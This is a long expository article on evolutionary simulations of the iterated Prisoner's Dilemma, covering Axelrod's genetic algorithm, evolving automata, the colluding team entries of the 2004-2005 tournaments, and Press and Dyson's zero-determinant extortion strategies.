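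5. The 20 offspring replaced their parents, and the cycle repeated for 50 generations.

If the average score is 400 and the standard deviation is 20, a string with 420 points gets two matings and a string with 380 gets none. Unlike the ecological simulation, this rule depends only on differences in score. It also gives moderately good strings some offspring. Breeding only the best strings would raise the next generation's score fastest, but it would quickly use up the variety that later improvement depends on.

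According to Holland, the method works because good strings share good parts. A part that raises the scores of the strings containing it becomes more common with each generation, and crossover can combine good parts from different parents. Crossover can also separate genes that work well together, especially if they are far apart. A single cut in a string of 70 genes can fall in 69 places. In Benilov's layout, the six genes for the assumed moves are adjacent, so only 5 of the 69 cuts separate any of them. The genes that apply after three joint cooperations and after three joint defections are at opposite ends of the other 64, so 63 cuts separate them. Mitchell notes that critics have questioned whether this theory's assumptions hold for real genetic algorithms.

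### Most runs end close to TFT

Axelrod ran the experiment 40 times under identical conditions. In most runs, the median member of the final population did about as well as TFT and behaved much like it. The evolved rules made the same choice as TFT in 95% of the situations they met, and they too did badly only against ADJUSTER. Five patterns appeared in the vast majority of the evolved strings:

| Axelrod's name | Last three rounds, oldest first | Choice |
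|---|---|---|
| Don't rock the boat | R, R, R | C |
| Be provocable | R, R, S | D |
| Accept an apology | T, S, R | C |
| Forget | S, R, R | C |
| Accept a rut | P, P, P | D |

A random string has all five with a probability of one in 32, so chance is not a plausible explanation. Three of the five let a rule continue cooperating after an exchange of defections, provided that the other player does too. If both players cooperate after T and S, the history becomes T, S, R, then S, R, R, then R, R, R, and the rule's genes for all three histories are set to C.

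Mitchell points out that a run of 50 generations tested at most 1,000 of about 10²¹ possible strings. The search was easier because it did not have to get all 64 genes right. Most games with these opponents consisted largely of cooperation, and during uninterrupted joint cooperation a player uses only the gene for R, R, R.

### Eleven runs that found something better

In 11 of the 40 runs, the median rule scored at least 450, which Axelrod counted as substantially better than TFT. Cooperation with everyone could not have produced that score. These rules exploited one of the eight representatives, which led to somewhat less cooperation with two others.

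These rules always defected on the first move, and sometimes on the second as well, then used the other player's replies to decide how to continue. They "apologized" to most of the opponents they could not exploit and reached mutual cooperation with them, but kept taking advantage of the one they could exploit. Such a rule has to identify its opponent from a few moves, have a way to exploit it, and avoid lasting trouble with everyone else. None of the submitted programs had managed all three. TESTER had tried much the same approach in 1980 and came 46th.

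Axelrod did not name the program that the new rules exploited, but the weights limit the possibilities. A rule that defects on all 151 moves against a program that always cooperates earns 755 points, 302 more than it would from mutual cooperation. Against FINK, that would add only 14 points to the weighted score, and against TESTER or SLOW-NEVER about 15, while the new rules needed 22 more than TFT. The exploited program was therefore probably one of the four with the largest weights. REVISED STATE TRANSITION is an obvious candidate, because Robert Leyland's program had already exploited it in 1980.

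The weights also give reason to doubt that these rules would have won the tournament. With a weight of 0.157, REVISED STATE TRANSITION counted as about ten of the 63 programs. Axelrod chose the weights to fit the scores of the submitted programs, none of which played like the new rules. A rule that found an unusual weakness in one representative would get credit for exploiting many programs that might not share it. Axelrod reported no games between the evolved rules and the full set of programs.

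Axelrod did not claim that the new rules were better than TFT in general. Mitchell and Forrest describe TFT as a generalist and the high scorers as specialists in one fixed environment. This specialization explains how they could beat every program that people had written. The 1980 entrants wrote their programs without seeing their opponents, whereas each run of the genetic algorithm tried hundreds of strings against the same eight opponents.

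### Would the exploiters starve?

Axelrod argued that in an ecological simulation these rules would destroy the basis of their own success by making their victim rarer. Harrington's program had died out in that way. Binmore accepts the argument for populations of ALLC, ALLD and TFT but rejects it as a general rule, because TAT-FOR-TIT, which opens with defection, can keep TFT out of a population that contains no victims. He calls Axelrod's 40 runs of 50 generations a pilot study and gives more weight to Daniel Probst's much longer simulations, which favoured rules that open with defection.

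What happens after the victims have gone depends on how the exploiters play against TFT and against each other. Take a rule that, like TESTER, defects once and then returns to cooperation if the other player retaliates. Over 151 moves, the payoffs are:

| | Against TFT | Against the probing rule |
|---|---|---|
| **TFT** | 453 | 452 |
| **Probing rule** | 452 | 451 |

TFT is ahead by one point whatever the proportions, so Axelrod is right that the probing rule would decline. But the decline would be very slow, because the rule's share would shrink relative to TFT's by only about 0.2% per generation. A small, steady supply of new players to exploit could easily make up for the lost point. Axelrod's evolved rules probably lost more by probing, because they lost some cooperation with two of the representatives. He did not report how they played against TFT or against copies of themselves, so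 his results do not show whether they would die out.

### Two parents or one

Axelrod then repeated the 40 runs without crossover, so each offspring inherited from a single parent and changed only by mutation. Most populations still did about as well as TFT, but only 5 of the 40 did substantially better, compared with 11 when each offspring had two parents. He concluded that sexual reproduction helps the search. This is plausible for rules that need several abilities at once, because crossover can combine a useful opening from one parent with a useful reply from the other.

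The evidence is weaker than it looks from the two numbers. Axelrod's chi-squared test was one-tailed, so it counted only differences in favour of two parents, and it gives a probability of about 0.047, just under the usual limit of 0.05. A two-tailed test gives 0.09. The simulation also left out the biological disadvantages of sex. Axelrod acknowledged that sexual species in which males give little help with the young need up to a twofold advantage to make up for having fewer offspring.

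### Commitments that are hard to undo

Most populations settled on reciprocity even though better rules existed. Axelrod called reciprocity a local maximum, meaning that any small change makes it worse. Changing only TFT's opening move, for example, produces Suspicious TFT, which scores 380 points against TFT instead of 453. An opening defection helps only if the rule already has good replies to what follows, and a population that never defects first has no chance to improve those replies. Axelrod found the better rules only because he ran the experiment many times, whereas a field biologist may have only one population to observe.

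Still, the runs lasted only 50 generations. Escape was rare in that time, but the runs don't show that a population of reciprocators would stay where it was for thousands of generations.

Repeated runs also showed that a gene can spread through a whole population even if it has little effect on the score. In some runs every member had the same gene for a history that almost never occurred, while in others every member had the opposite gene. Such genes spread by "hitch-hiking" on useful genes in the same string. This is more likely in small populations. Even if parents were chosen at random, a population of 20 would lose about a twentieth of its remaining variation in each generation, and more than 90% in 50 generations, apart from what mutation put back.

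The six genes for the assumed moves illustrate a different kind of accident. Within a run, nearly all strings soon had the same imaginary history, but that history differed between runs. The choice of history was arbitrary, but sharing one was useful because the assumed history determines which genes control the first moves, and selection can improve those genes only if their role stays the same. Once a population's other genes have adapted to one history, a string with a different one opens the game with genes that evolved for other situations, so an early accident can limit how the population evolves later.

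### Strategies that evolve against one another

In his last experiment, Axelrod dropped the eight representatives and let each string play the other 19 members of its population. This is coevolution, because each string's opponents evolve along with it. He ran the experiment ten times with two parents per offspring.

Cooperation fell at first, because few random strings respond much to what their opponent does, and defecting scores better against an unresponsive opponent. As defectors spread, everyone's score dropped. After ten or twenty generations, some strings began to reciprocate the cooperation they met. These strings scored very well with each other and lost little to defectors, so they spread, and scores rose again.

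The early fall reflects the choice of opponents. When the economist Robert Marks repeated the scoring against the eight representatives in 1989, unconditional cooperation (ALLC) scored about 399 and unconditional defection (ALLD) only 320, because most of the eight were willing to cooperate and ready to retaliate. The random strings that began the second experiment had not yet evolved either trait. Reciprocity had to evolve there, but it was already common among the opponents in the first experiment.

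The payoffs also explain why recovery is uncertain. If a population has collapsed to 19 ALLD players and one TFT player, TFT averages 150 points a game and the defectors just over 151. The difference is small, but Axelrod's mating rule measures it against the standard deviation of the scores, which is only about a quarter of a point. The TFT player is more than four standard deviations below the average and gets no offspring. If there were two TFT players, they would average about 166 points and the defectors 151, and TFT would spread at once. A population can avoid this problem if it still contains some variety when cooperation collapses, but in a population of 20 that is partly luck.

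In Benilov's reconstruction, cooperation fell in all ten coevolution runs, as in Axelrod's, but only two had recovered by generation 50. In runs of 100 generations, four out of ten reached high levels of cooperation. Axelrod printed one run as typical without saying how many of his ten had recovered. Nobody can check this by running his original program, because the archive for his 1997 book does not have the code, according to the University of Michigan Center for the Study of Complex Systems' *Evolving New Strategies* (1996). Benilov attributed the discrepancies partly to small differences in the genetic settings.

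His attempt to repeat the first experiment is less informative. None of his median rules scored 5% above TFT, but he had translated the eight opponents by hand from Fortran into Java, and TFT scored 378 points against his versions instead of about 428. That fault cannot have affected the coevolution runs, because the strings in them played only each other.

Benilov thought that cooperation, once established, was more stable than defection, but a hundred generations are too few to show that. Hoffmann's simulations, which used a similar genetic algorithm, cycled between cooperation and defection over thousands of generations. Axelrod's runs ended 30 or 40 generations after cooperation began to recover, so they could show how reciprocity starts among random strategies but not how long it lasts. He thought that runs of tens of thousands of generations were already feasible.

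## Populations of evolving automata, from 1989

Axelrod's genetic algorithm bred look-up tables with one gene for each possible run of three rounds, so they could not respond to anything older. An automaton's internal state can carry the effect of one event through the rest of the game. The economists Robert Marks and John Miller therefore bred automata and made them play one another. Axelrod had made his tables play one another only in his last experiment. Miller described his version in a 1989 working paper and published it in 1996 as *The Coevolution of Automata in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*.

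### A machine in 148 bits

Miller's machines had 16 states. Four bits can number 16 states, from 0000 to 1111, so the first four bits of a string give the starting state. Each state then takes nine bits: one for its move, four for the next state if the other player cooperates, and four for the next state if the other player defects. That makes 4 + 16 × 9 = 148 bits. With 1 for cooperation and 0 for defection, TFT can look like this:

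| Part of the string | Bits | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0000 | Begin in state 0 |
| State 0 | 1 0000 0001 | Cooperate; stay after cooperation, go to state 1 after defection |
| State 1 | 0 0000 0001 | Defect; go to state 0 after cooperation, stay after defection |
| States 2 to 15 | any 126 bits | Never reached |

Smucker, Stanley and Ashlock (1994) report in *Analyzing Social Network Structures in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* that each machine played 150 rounds against every member of its population, including itself. Every game had the same length, but a machine with 16 states cannot count to 150 against a partner that cooperates steadily, so it could not save a defection for the last round. Miller also ran versions in which a machine sometimes received a false report of its partner's move.

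Average scores fell at first and recovered within a few generations as reciprocating machines spread, much as in Axelrod's coevolution runs. Hoffmann gives figures for how the evolved machines replied to their partners' moves. The table compares these with the same figures for familiar strategies, counted over each strategy's states.

| | Cooperation answered with cooperation | Defection answered with defection |
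|---|---|---|
| TFT | 100% | 100% |
| GRIM | 50% | 100% |
| PAVLOV | 50% | 50% |
| ALLC | 100% | 0% |
| ALLD | 0% | 100% |
| Miller's evolved machines | about 44% | about 70% |

Machines with random bits would average about 50% in both columns, so the 70% is a sign of selection for retaliation, while the 44% is slightly below chance. The 44% doesn't mean that the machines rarely cooperated, because two machines that cooperate steadily use only a few of their states, and selection has no effect on the rest.

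Only 3% of the evolved behaviour worked like GRIM, locking a machine into a fixed course for the rest of the game. GRIM had grown to more than half of the population when Linster started with every strategy of one or two states. A 5% misperception rate reduced cooperation among Miller's machines but did not produce populations of defectors. It also left fewer responses unused, since errors push a machine into states it would not otherwise visit.

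### Memory that can grow

Kristian Lindgren (1991) let the strategies' memory change along with their moves. According to the economist W. Brian Arthur's introduction to the paper (in *Simple Dynamics with Rich Implications*), each player in a fixed-size population played all the others in every generation. Successful strategies multiplied, poor ones died out, and players occasionally made mistakes. A mutation could change a strategy's instructions or lengthen its memory.

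A strategy's memory can grow without changing how it plays. Two letters can represent a strategy's replies to cooperation and defection, in that order, so TFT is CD. Doubling the string gives CDCD, the four-letter form of TFT. Mutation can then produce strategies such as GRIM and PAVLOV, which a two-letter string cannot express.

Lindgren's populations increasingly adopted strategies with longer memories, but unevenly. Long stable periods ended when other strategies suddenly replaced the dominant ones. *Generic Behavior in the Lindgren Non-Spatial Model of Iterated Two Player Games* (1998) found this pattern across a wide range of settings, but not in control runs without adaptation, so chance changes in the population are not enough to explain it.

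### Mutation without crossover

David Fogel (1993) evolved automata by mutation alone. Cooperation emerged much as it had in the studies with crossover, and the number of players made little difference. It evolved more readily when the temptation payoff T was smaller. Crossover had seemed to help find rules that beat TFT in Axelrod's runs against fixed opponents, but Fogel's results show that reciprocity can evolve without it.

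In a later experiment, Fogel also let the machines evolve the length of their games. Populations that played longer games often, but not always, scored higher.

### Choosing and refusing partners

In all these studies a machine had to play whomever it met. Ann Stanley, Dan Ashlock and Leigh Tesfatsion let players choose their partners and turn others down. They developed the model further with Mark Smucker in *Preferential Partner Selection in an Evolutionary Study of Prisoner's Dilemma*.

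Each player keeps an estimate of the payoff it can expect from every other player. In the version that Smucker and colleagues studied, all estimates start at 3 points. After each meeting, the new estimate is 70% of the old one plus 30% of the payoff just received. In every round, a player makes an offer to the partner with the highest estimate and refuses offers from anyone whose estimate is below 1.6. A refused player gets 1 point for that round. A player whose estimates are all below 1.6 gets 1.6 points.

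These numbers determine how much defection a player will tolerate. If ALLC meets ALLD, ALLC's estimate falls from 3 to 2.1 and then to 1.47, so ALLD takes 10 points before ALLC refuses to play it again. ALLC can therefore survive among defectors without retaliating. A partner who defects every second round is refused after its third defection. But one who defects every third round keeps the estimate just above 1.6 and can continue indefinitely, averaging 3.67 points a round to the victim's 2. Ashlock and colleagues found that exploiters used choice to keep playing such victims, although refusal shut out those who defected often.

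Each population had 30 machines, and the best 20 survived each generation and produced 10 offspring. Most populations reached almost full cooperation, and in the earlier study by Stanley and her co-authors they reached it faster and more often than when everyone had to play everyone. When players were intolerant, or isolation and refusal carried small penalties, some populations ended with nobody playing. With the payoffs above, two defectors stop meeting after four rounds of joint defection, because staying alone earns 1.6 points and defecting together earns 1. In populations between full cooperation and no play, members defected a few times and then cooperated.

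Hoffmann objects that letting players leave arguably turns the game into something other than a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. But Smucker and colleagues noticed that evolution can produce a substitute when the rules do not let players leave. In the ordinary game, they found populations whose members defected on the first move and then cooperated with anyone who had done the same. The opening defection works like a password, as it does for TAT-FOR-TIT. They saw no sign of such passwords when players could refuse each other directly.

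### Cycles and the rate of mutation

Hoffmann's simulations cycled between cooperation and defection as ALLC players drifted into populations of TFT or GRIM players and allowed ALLD players to invade. Higher mutation rates helped this drift.

A penalty for complexity can slow the cycles without necessarily favouring cooperation. Even a small penalty per state keeps Suspicious TFT from drifting into a population of ALLD players and letting cooperators in. Hoffmann and Waring found that such penalties made settled populations more stable because they prevented this kind of drift. In Linster's simulations, too, the penalties favoured ALLD.

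Mutation can also promote cooperation. Toupo, Rand and Strogatz (2015), in *Limit Cycles Sparked by Mutation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied very large populations of ALLC, ALLD and TFT players. Without mutation, ALLD dominated, but many patterns of mutation led to cycles with substantial cooperation. Mutation keeps reintroducing both the players that defectors exploit and the reciprocators that can replace defectors. That may be why *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity* (2023) found that intermediate rates helped most. Iliopoulos, Hintze and Adami (2010), in *Critical Dynamics in the Evolution of Stochastic Strategies*, found that the mutation rate, the speed at which players are replaced and the length of memory determine whether stochastic strategies evolve towards cooperation or defection.

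### Errors that lead to ALLD

Miller's finding that reciprocity survives errors did not hold in a later experiment with a similar design. Ioannou (2013), in *Coevolution Of Finite Automata With Errors*, used populations of 30 machines with at most eight states and games of 200 rounds. The best 20 machines survived each generation. To fill the other ten places, the program drew pairs of machines, copied the better of each pair and changed one element of the copy at random. Each run lasted 500 generations, with 30 runs at each error rate.

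With no errors or with 1% of each kind, the winners were varied machines that all responded to their opponents. At 2%, ALLD won 15 of the 30 runs, and at 20% it won nearly all of them. The rate at which it won half depended on the kind of error:

| Kind of error | Rate at which ALLD won half the runs |
|---|---|
| Both kinds together | 2% |
| Misperception only | between 3.8% and 3.9% |
| Misimplementation only | 5.3% |

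Misperception is worse for cooperation than misimplementation because it never affects ALLD, which ignores what its opponent does. Misimplementation sometimes makes ALLD cooperate by accident.

ALLD's success at 2% is surprising, because Ioannou's calculations show that TFT can invade ALLD at that rate. When both kinds of error occur 2% of the time, two TFT players average 2.25 points a move against each other, and two ALLD players average 1.06. TFT earns 1.02 against ALLD, which earns 1.21. If two of the 30 players use TFT, they average 1.10 points and the defectors 1.07. At 20%, ALLD earns 2.29 against TFT, more than TFT earns against itself, and no number of TFT players can stop it from invading.

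Something other than TFT must therefore have weakened cooperation at low error rates. Ioannou suggests that errors hide deliberate defections, since a partner cannot tell an attempt at exploitation from an accident. Consistent with this, the evolved machines reciprocated cooperation less often, punished defection more consistently and used fewer states as errors became more common.

Ioannou's results conflict with Miller's at 5% misperception, and with a simulation by Bjørn Lomborg in which even 12.5% noise made little qualitative difference. Ioannou's high mutation rate may be one reason. Each element of a new string had a 4% chance of changing, and when he raised this to 8% or 12%, ALLD did even better. He also tried machines with 16 states, as many as Miller's had, and the results held, so the number of states does not explain the conflict.

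### Probst's mean machines

Daniel Probst's simulations challenged reciprocity without relying on errors. Binmore reports that Probst, first for a master's thesis in Basel and then for a doctorate, ran a very large number of simulations for very long periods, with no effective limit on complexity. Reciprocators such as TFT succeeded early but did not last. The long-run winners were what Binmore calls mean machines, which defect first, keep exploiting any opponent that lets them, and cooperate only with those that retaliate. TAT-FOR-TIT is the simplest example.

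Binmore takes Probst's results as proof that Axelrod was wrong to expect exploitative rules to fade once they ran out of victims. But he adds his own condition that a small fraction of players worth exploiting must keep entering the population.

In *Evolution, Automata and the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Probst proposed an evolutionary process with a constant inflow of simple mutants. He then proved, in *Evolution, Automata and Repeated Games* (1992), that if the simplest mutants arrive often, a lasting population can contain only five types of machine. All five have three states, cooperate with one another and give the best possible reply to the frequent mutants.

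The simplest machines are ALLC and ALLD, and TFT does not reply well to both. It earns 3 points a move against ALLC when it could earn 5. TAT-FOR-TIT exploits ALLC fully, but it keeps offering cooperation to ALLD and averages half a point instead of 1. A third state solves the problem. A machine can defect until the other player defects, and play TFT from then on, starting with cooperation:

| Opponent | Machine's moves | Opponent's moves | Long-run average |
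|---|---|---|---|
| ALLC | D D D D D D | C C C C C C | 5 |
| ALLD | D C D D D D | D D D D D D | 1 |
| Its own copy | D C C C C C | D C C C C C | 3 |
| TFT | D D C D C D | C D D C D C | 2.5 |

The last row shows how meanness hurts a machine. The machine cooperates to apologize to TFT just as TFT retaliates, and the two take turns defecting from then on. A machine with more states can avoid this, as TESTER did in 1980.

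The number of exploitable players a mean machine needs thus depends on how many states it may have. The table below gives the share of ALLC players above which a single newcomer does better than TFT. It assumes games of 151 moves and a population made up almost entirely of TFT and ALLC players, who each earn 453 points per game with one another.

| Newcomer | States | Points against ALLC | Points against TFT | ALLC share needed |
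|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAT-FOR-TIT | 2 | 755 | 305 | 33% |
| Defects until the other player defects, then plays TFT | 3 | 755 | 376 | 20% |
| Alternates defection and cooperation until the other player defects, then plays TFT | 4 | 605 | 452 | 0.7% |
| Defects once, then plays TFT if punished and ALLD if not | 5 | 753 | 452 | 0.3% |

A newcomer with four or five states can exploit ALLC while losing only one point to TFT, so it needs very few ALLC players to succeed. In a population of 30, a single ALLC player makes up 3%. Limiting machines to two or three states therefore protects TFT, because exploiters then need so many ALLC players that they will rarely get started.

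If no new exploitable strategies appear, the machines with four or five states decline, as Axelrod argued, because they always score one point less than TFT. But that disadvantage would cut their share by only about a tenth over 50 generations. Axelrod's runs were too short to show whether these machines would fade, though a much longer run without new exploitable strategies would probably support him.

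Once TAT-FOR-TIT or the three-state machine makes up about half of the population, it does better than TFT, even with no players left to exploit. A temporary abundance of ALLC players could take either one past that point, and it would then remain in the population.

Errors weaken Axelrod's argument further. If players make rare mistakes in a very long game, TAT-FOR-TIT averages 2.25 points a move against TFT, the same as two TFT players earn from each other. Two TAT-FOR-TIT players recover from mistakes quickly and earn almost 3. TAT-FOR-TIT can therefore spread among TFT players without anyone to exploit, though ALLD also earns about 3 points a move against it. But errors also leave fewer players to exploit, because they reveal ALLC players who could otherwise go unnoticed among reciprocators.

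Probst's result is thus more likely where runs are long, newcomers keep arriving and strategies may be fairly complex. These conditions are not unusual, and even without newcomers from outside, mutation can turn reciprocators into strategies that others can exploit. A student project by Hourigan and Eck, *The Genetic Algorithm, the Evolution of Cooperation, and "Niceness"*, gives some support. They bred automata from random beginnings and found that cooperation evolved, but niceness was unstable unless they added selective pressure in its favour.

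### What the code makes easy

How often mutation turns a reciprocator into an exploitable strategy depends on how the strategies are encoded. The table gives the smallest number of changes that turn TFT into another strategy. The automaton uses the layout shown earlier, and Axelrod's look-up table starts as if both players had cooperated for three rounds before the game.

| From TFT to | Bits to change in the automaton | Genes to change in the look-up table |
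|---|---|---|
| ALLC | 1 | 4 |
| GRIM | 1 | 7 |
| ALLD | 1 | 8 |

In the automaton, TFT defects in only one state, and changing that state's move produces ALLC. At the rate Smucker and colleagues used, 0.5% per bit, this happens to about one TFT offspring in 200. In the look-up table, four genes make TFT defect after it has cooperated three times in a row and the other player has just defected. All four must change to produce ALLC. They can change one at a time, since a population that always cooperates never uses them, but ALLC players, which defectors can exploit, still take longer to appear.

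Some changes to a strategy are easier to make in a table than in an automaton. Making TFT forgive a defection that follows two rounds of joint cooperation takes one gene in the table, but the automaton needs two extra states to keep track of the last two rounds. Other strategies do not fit in the table at all. A machine that tolerates one defection and defects for good after the second needs only three states, but a table covers a fixed number of recent rounds, which cannot show whether an earlier defection occurred. *Memory depth of finite state machine strategies for the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (2019) points out that a machine's memory is often infinite in this sense, and gives a method for calculating it, so that researchers can compare strategies written in different codes.

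The encoding also determines where evolution starts. Ashlock and colleagues studied how random 16-state machines play against copies of themselves, and found that choosing every part of a machine at random strongly favours simple strategies. Their machines attach moves to the transitions between states instead of to the states, and about one in 20 random machines of this kind cooperates with its copy on every move. A strategy whose move was chosen at random for every possible history would have a one in 2¹⁵⁰ chance of cooperating with its copy for 150 rounds. Machines return to states they have already visited, so a few cooperative moves are enough to keep them cooperating for ever.

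In a population of 30, this gives an average of only one or two machines that cooperate with their copies throughout. Such small differences in the starting population can decide a run. Ashlock and colleagues found that when players' estimates of their partners depended mostly on recent payoffs, populations in which nobody played appeared only when few cooperative machines were expected at the start. They repeated many of their experiments with Miller's kind of machine and got broadly similar results, with some subtle differences. This suggests that the choice between two kinds of automaton matters less than the choice between an automaton and a table.

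## Teams of entries and extortionate strategies, from 2004

Axelrod accepted one program from each contestant, so nobody could enter several programs that helped one another. The organisers of two later competitions dropped this limit. According to their book, *The Iterated Prisoners' Dilemma*, they held the competitions in July 2004 and April 2005 to mark twenty years since *The Evolution of Cooperation*. In 2004 the same 223 programs played in two leagues, one under Axelrod's rules and one with noise. The payoffs were 5, 3, 1 and 0, as in Axelrod's tournaments.

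### How the Southampton team won

A group at the University of Southampton entered 112 programs, half the field. Rogers, Dash and colleagues (2007), in *Coordinating team players within a noisy Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament*, describe how their entries worked together. Each program began with a fixed sequence of moves, whatever its opponent did, and compared the opponent's opening moves with the team's codes. This was a longer version of TAT-FOR-TIT's opening defection. One program in each team was the leader and had its own code. After the opening, the programs played as follows:

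| | Against the leader | Against an ordinary member | Against an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary member** | Always cooperates | Always cooperates | Always defects |
| **Leader** | Always cooperates | Always defects | Cooperates twice, then plays TFT |

A leader could take 5 points on almost every move from each ordinary member, or nearly 1,000 points in a game of 200 moves, compared with 600 each for two players who cooperate throughout. Outsiders who met an ordinary member could soon earn only 0 or 1 point a move.

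Noise made the codes harder to read. If one move in ten goes wrong, two players both complete a seven-move opening without error only 23% of the time. The team therefore used error-correcting codes, which engineers developed for sending messages over unreliable channels. In 2004 its opening carried a four-move code word in seven moves, and the receiver could correct one mistake. This raised the chance of mutual recognition to 72%. In 2005 the team used 15 moves and could correct three mistakes, which raised the chance to 89%.

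Slany and Kienreich, in *On some winning strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, give the leading scores in the 2004 league without noise:

| Rank | Program | Entrant | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | StarSN | Southampton | 117,057 |
| 2 | StarS | Southampton | 110,611 |
| 3 | StarSL | Southampton | 110,511 |
| 4 | GRIM | Standard entry | 100,611 |
| 5 | OmegaTitForTat | Slany and Kienreich | 100,604 |
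| 6 | ADEPT | Slany and Kienreich | 96,291 |

Southampton also won the noisy league. TFT was not among the top ten programs in the league without noise. Grossman (2004), in *New Tack Wins Prisoner's Dilemma*, reported that the team had displaced TFT, the long-term winner. But the winning leader played TFT against programs from outside the team, so its win reflects the help of its 27 helpers more than any weakness in TFT.

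GRIM, which had come 52nd in 1980, was the best program outside the team. Slany and Kienreich attribute this to the many team members that always defected against outsiders. GRIM loses points to such an opponent only once, whereas OmegaTitForTat loses a little each time it tries to restore cooperation. GRIM also played 0.92% more moves on average, and without that advantage OmegaTitForTat would have finished ahead of it. OmegaTitForTat is TFT with two additions much like those in k42r, which nearly won in 1980: it cooperates twice to end an echo, and it defects for good against an opponent that seems to play at random.

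### What the total score rewarded

Total points reward a program for what its opponents give it, and in 2004 contestants could supply their own opponents. Slany and Kienreich calculated how many helpers a leader needs. Suppose that the best independent program averages A points a move against ordinary opponents and the leader averages B. If the helpers give the leader T points a move and hold everyone else to P, the leader wins when the helpers' share of the field exceeds

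(A − B)/(T − P + A − B).

With A = 3 and B = 2.5, that share is 0.5/4.5, or 11%. If the leader scores as well against outsiders as the best independent program does, one helper is enough.

Slany and Kienreich had tried to exploit this by submitting more than 11,000 numbered copies of one helper, but the organisers admitted only one. They also entered a leader and a helper under the name of an invented Romanian student, and the organisers did not notice. They later proved that no general procedure can decide whether any two programs collude. The proof depends on programs that might run forever, but tournament programs have to move in a limited time, so an organiser can watch them play. It is harder to tell whether apparent collusion is deliberate. In the 2005 league for single entries, two weak programs seemed to be feeding points to the winner, but they treated OmegaTitForTat in much the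 same way, and Slany and Kienreich had not arranged it.

For 2005 the organisers allowed at most 20 programs per institution. Slany and Kienreich's team won the league without noise, and Southampton won the noisy one, where its best program finished 5% ahead of the next program. Au (2006) examined the noisy league's 165 programs in *An Analysis of Derived Belief Strategy's Performance*. Three teams had entered 60 of them. Au's best program, DBSz, came third without helpers. It builds a model of its opponent and treats an isolated departure from that model as a probable error. It averaged about 530 points a game against cooperative programs but about 260 against the teams' helpers.

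Au then recalculated the scores without some of the helpers. DBSz passed the second-placed leader when he removed three helpers from each team, and the Southampton leader when he removed nine. With all the helpers included, TFT did not reach the top 25, although many of the programs that did were modified versions of it.

One remedy is to hold repeated rounds and drop the low scorers, so that the helpers disappear and their leader loses the points they gave it, much as Harrington's program lost its source of points in Axelrod's ecological simulation. Rogers and colleagues cite work showing that this is moderately effective without noise, but it failed in their own test with noise. They put one leader and four ordinary members in a field with 18 well-known strategies, with one move in ten going wrong. The leader averaged 2.57 points a move and the members 2.29, while the best outsider averaged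 2.22 and TFT 2.10. Two members who recognise each other ignore errors and average 2.89, compared with 2.25 for two TFT players, which more than makes up for the points they give the leader. When the lowest overall scorer dropped out after each round, the team won all 500 trials.

### Strategies that fix a relation between the scores

A Southampton leader took more than its share because its partners were programmed to let it. In 2012 the physicists William Press and Freeman Dyson showed that a player can do something similar to an opponent without such an arrangement. Their paper, *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, concerns memory-one strategies, which respond only to the last round and are the kind that Nowak and Sigmund simulated in 1993. Each strategy has four probabilities of cooperating, p₁ to p₄, which apply after CC, CD, DC and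 DD, with the player's own move first. TFT is (1, 0, 1, 0) and PAVLOV is (1, 0, 0, 1).

The mathematician Ethan Akin later found a short way to derive their result. Let v with a subscript be the share of rounds with a given outcome in a very long game. The player cooperates in a share v_CC + v_CD of all rounds. The four probabilities give the share of *next* rounds in which the player cooperates: p₁v_CC + p₂v_CD + p₃v_DC + p₄v_DD. Shifting a very long game by one round changes nothing, so the two shares are equal:

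(p₁ − 1)v_CC + (p₂ − 1)v_CD + p₃v_DC + p₄v_DD = 0.

The opponent's strategy does not appear in this equation, which therefore holds against any opponent, however long its memory.

Now take the strategy (11/13, 1/2, 7/26, 0). Putting these numbers into the equation and multiplying by 26 gives

−4v_CC − 13v_CD + 7v_DC = 0.

The next table shows what each outcome is worth to the two players, measured from the joint-defection payoff P = 1.

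| Outcome | Own gain over P | Opponent's gain over P | Own gain minus 3 × opponent's |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 2 | 2 | −4 |
| CD | −1 | 4 | −13 |
| DC | 4 | −1 | 7 |
| DD | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column contains the same coefficients as the equation, so over the whole game the player's gain over P minus three times the opponent's averages zero. Whatever the opponent does, the player gains three times as much over P on average. Press and Dyson called this extortion.

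For any other factor χ, the last column becomes own gain minus χ times the opponent's gain. Multiplying it by a small enough positive number, then adding 1 to the first two entries, gives the four probabilities. With χ = 1 the column is 0, −5, 5, 0, and multiplying by 1/5 gives (1, 0, 1, 0). TFT is therefore the fair member of the family and forces the two scores to be equal. A player can also fix the opponent's score. Against (2/3, 0, 2/3, 1/3), every opponent averages exactly 2 points. Press and Dyson named all of these zero-determinant strategies because their own proof wrote the scores as determinants, one of which has to be zero.

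The extortioner's opponent can raise its own score only by raising the extortioner's by three times as much. Its best reply is always to cooperate, which earns it 1.91 points a move and the extortioner 3.73. A player who adjusts step by step towards a higher score, without thinking about why the other behaves as it does, will tend to end up always cooperating. An opponent who understands the situation can refuse to cooperate until the terms improve, and both earn 1 point a move in the meantime. Press and Dyson compared this to the ultimatum game, in which one person proposes how to divide a sum and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing.

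### Extortion in a tournament

The biologists Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin ran a tournament in 2012 with two strategies from this family, EXTORT-2 and ZDGTFT-2. The other entrants, listed in Axelrod-Python, included ALLC, ALLD, TFT, GRIM, generous TFT, PAVLOV, TIT FOR TWO TATS and a version of JOSS. EXTORT-2, or (8/9, 1/2, 1/3, 0), forces its own gain over P to be twice the opponent's. ZDGTFT-2, or (1, 1/8, 1, 1/4), always falls short of R, which is 3 points, by twice as much as its opponent does. It therefore cannot outscore any opponent in a long game, but it gives every opponent a reason to cooperate, because the opponent gets the full 3 points only if both cooperate.

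EXTORT-2 won many of its matches, but ZDGTFT-2 had the highest average score. Long-run average scores against the extortioner with factor 3 illustrate why. When both players use zero-determinant strategies, the two linear relations they enforce determine the scores.

| Opponent | Extortioner's points a move | Opponent's points a move |
|---|---|---|
| ALLC | 3.73 | 1.91 |
| PAVLOV | 2.36 | 1.45 |
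| ZDGTFT-2 | 2.20 | 1.40 |
| TFT | 1 | 1 |
| ALLD | 1 | 1 |
| Its own copy | 1 | 1 |

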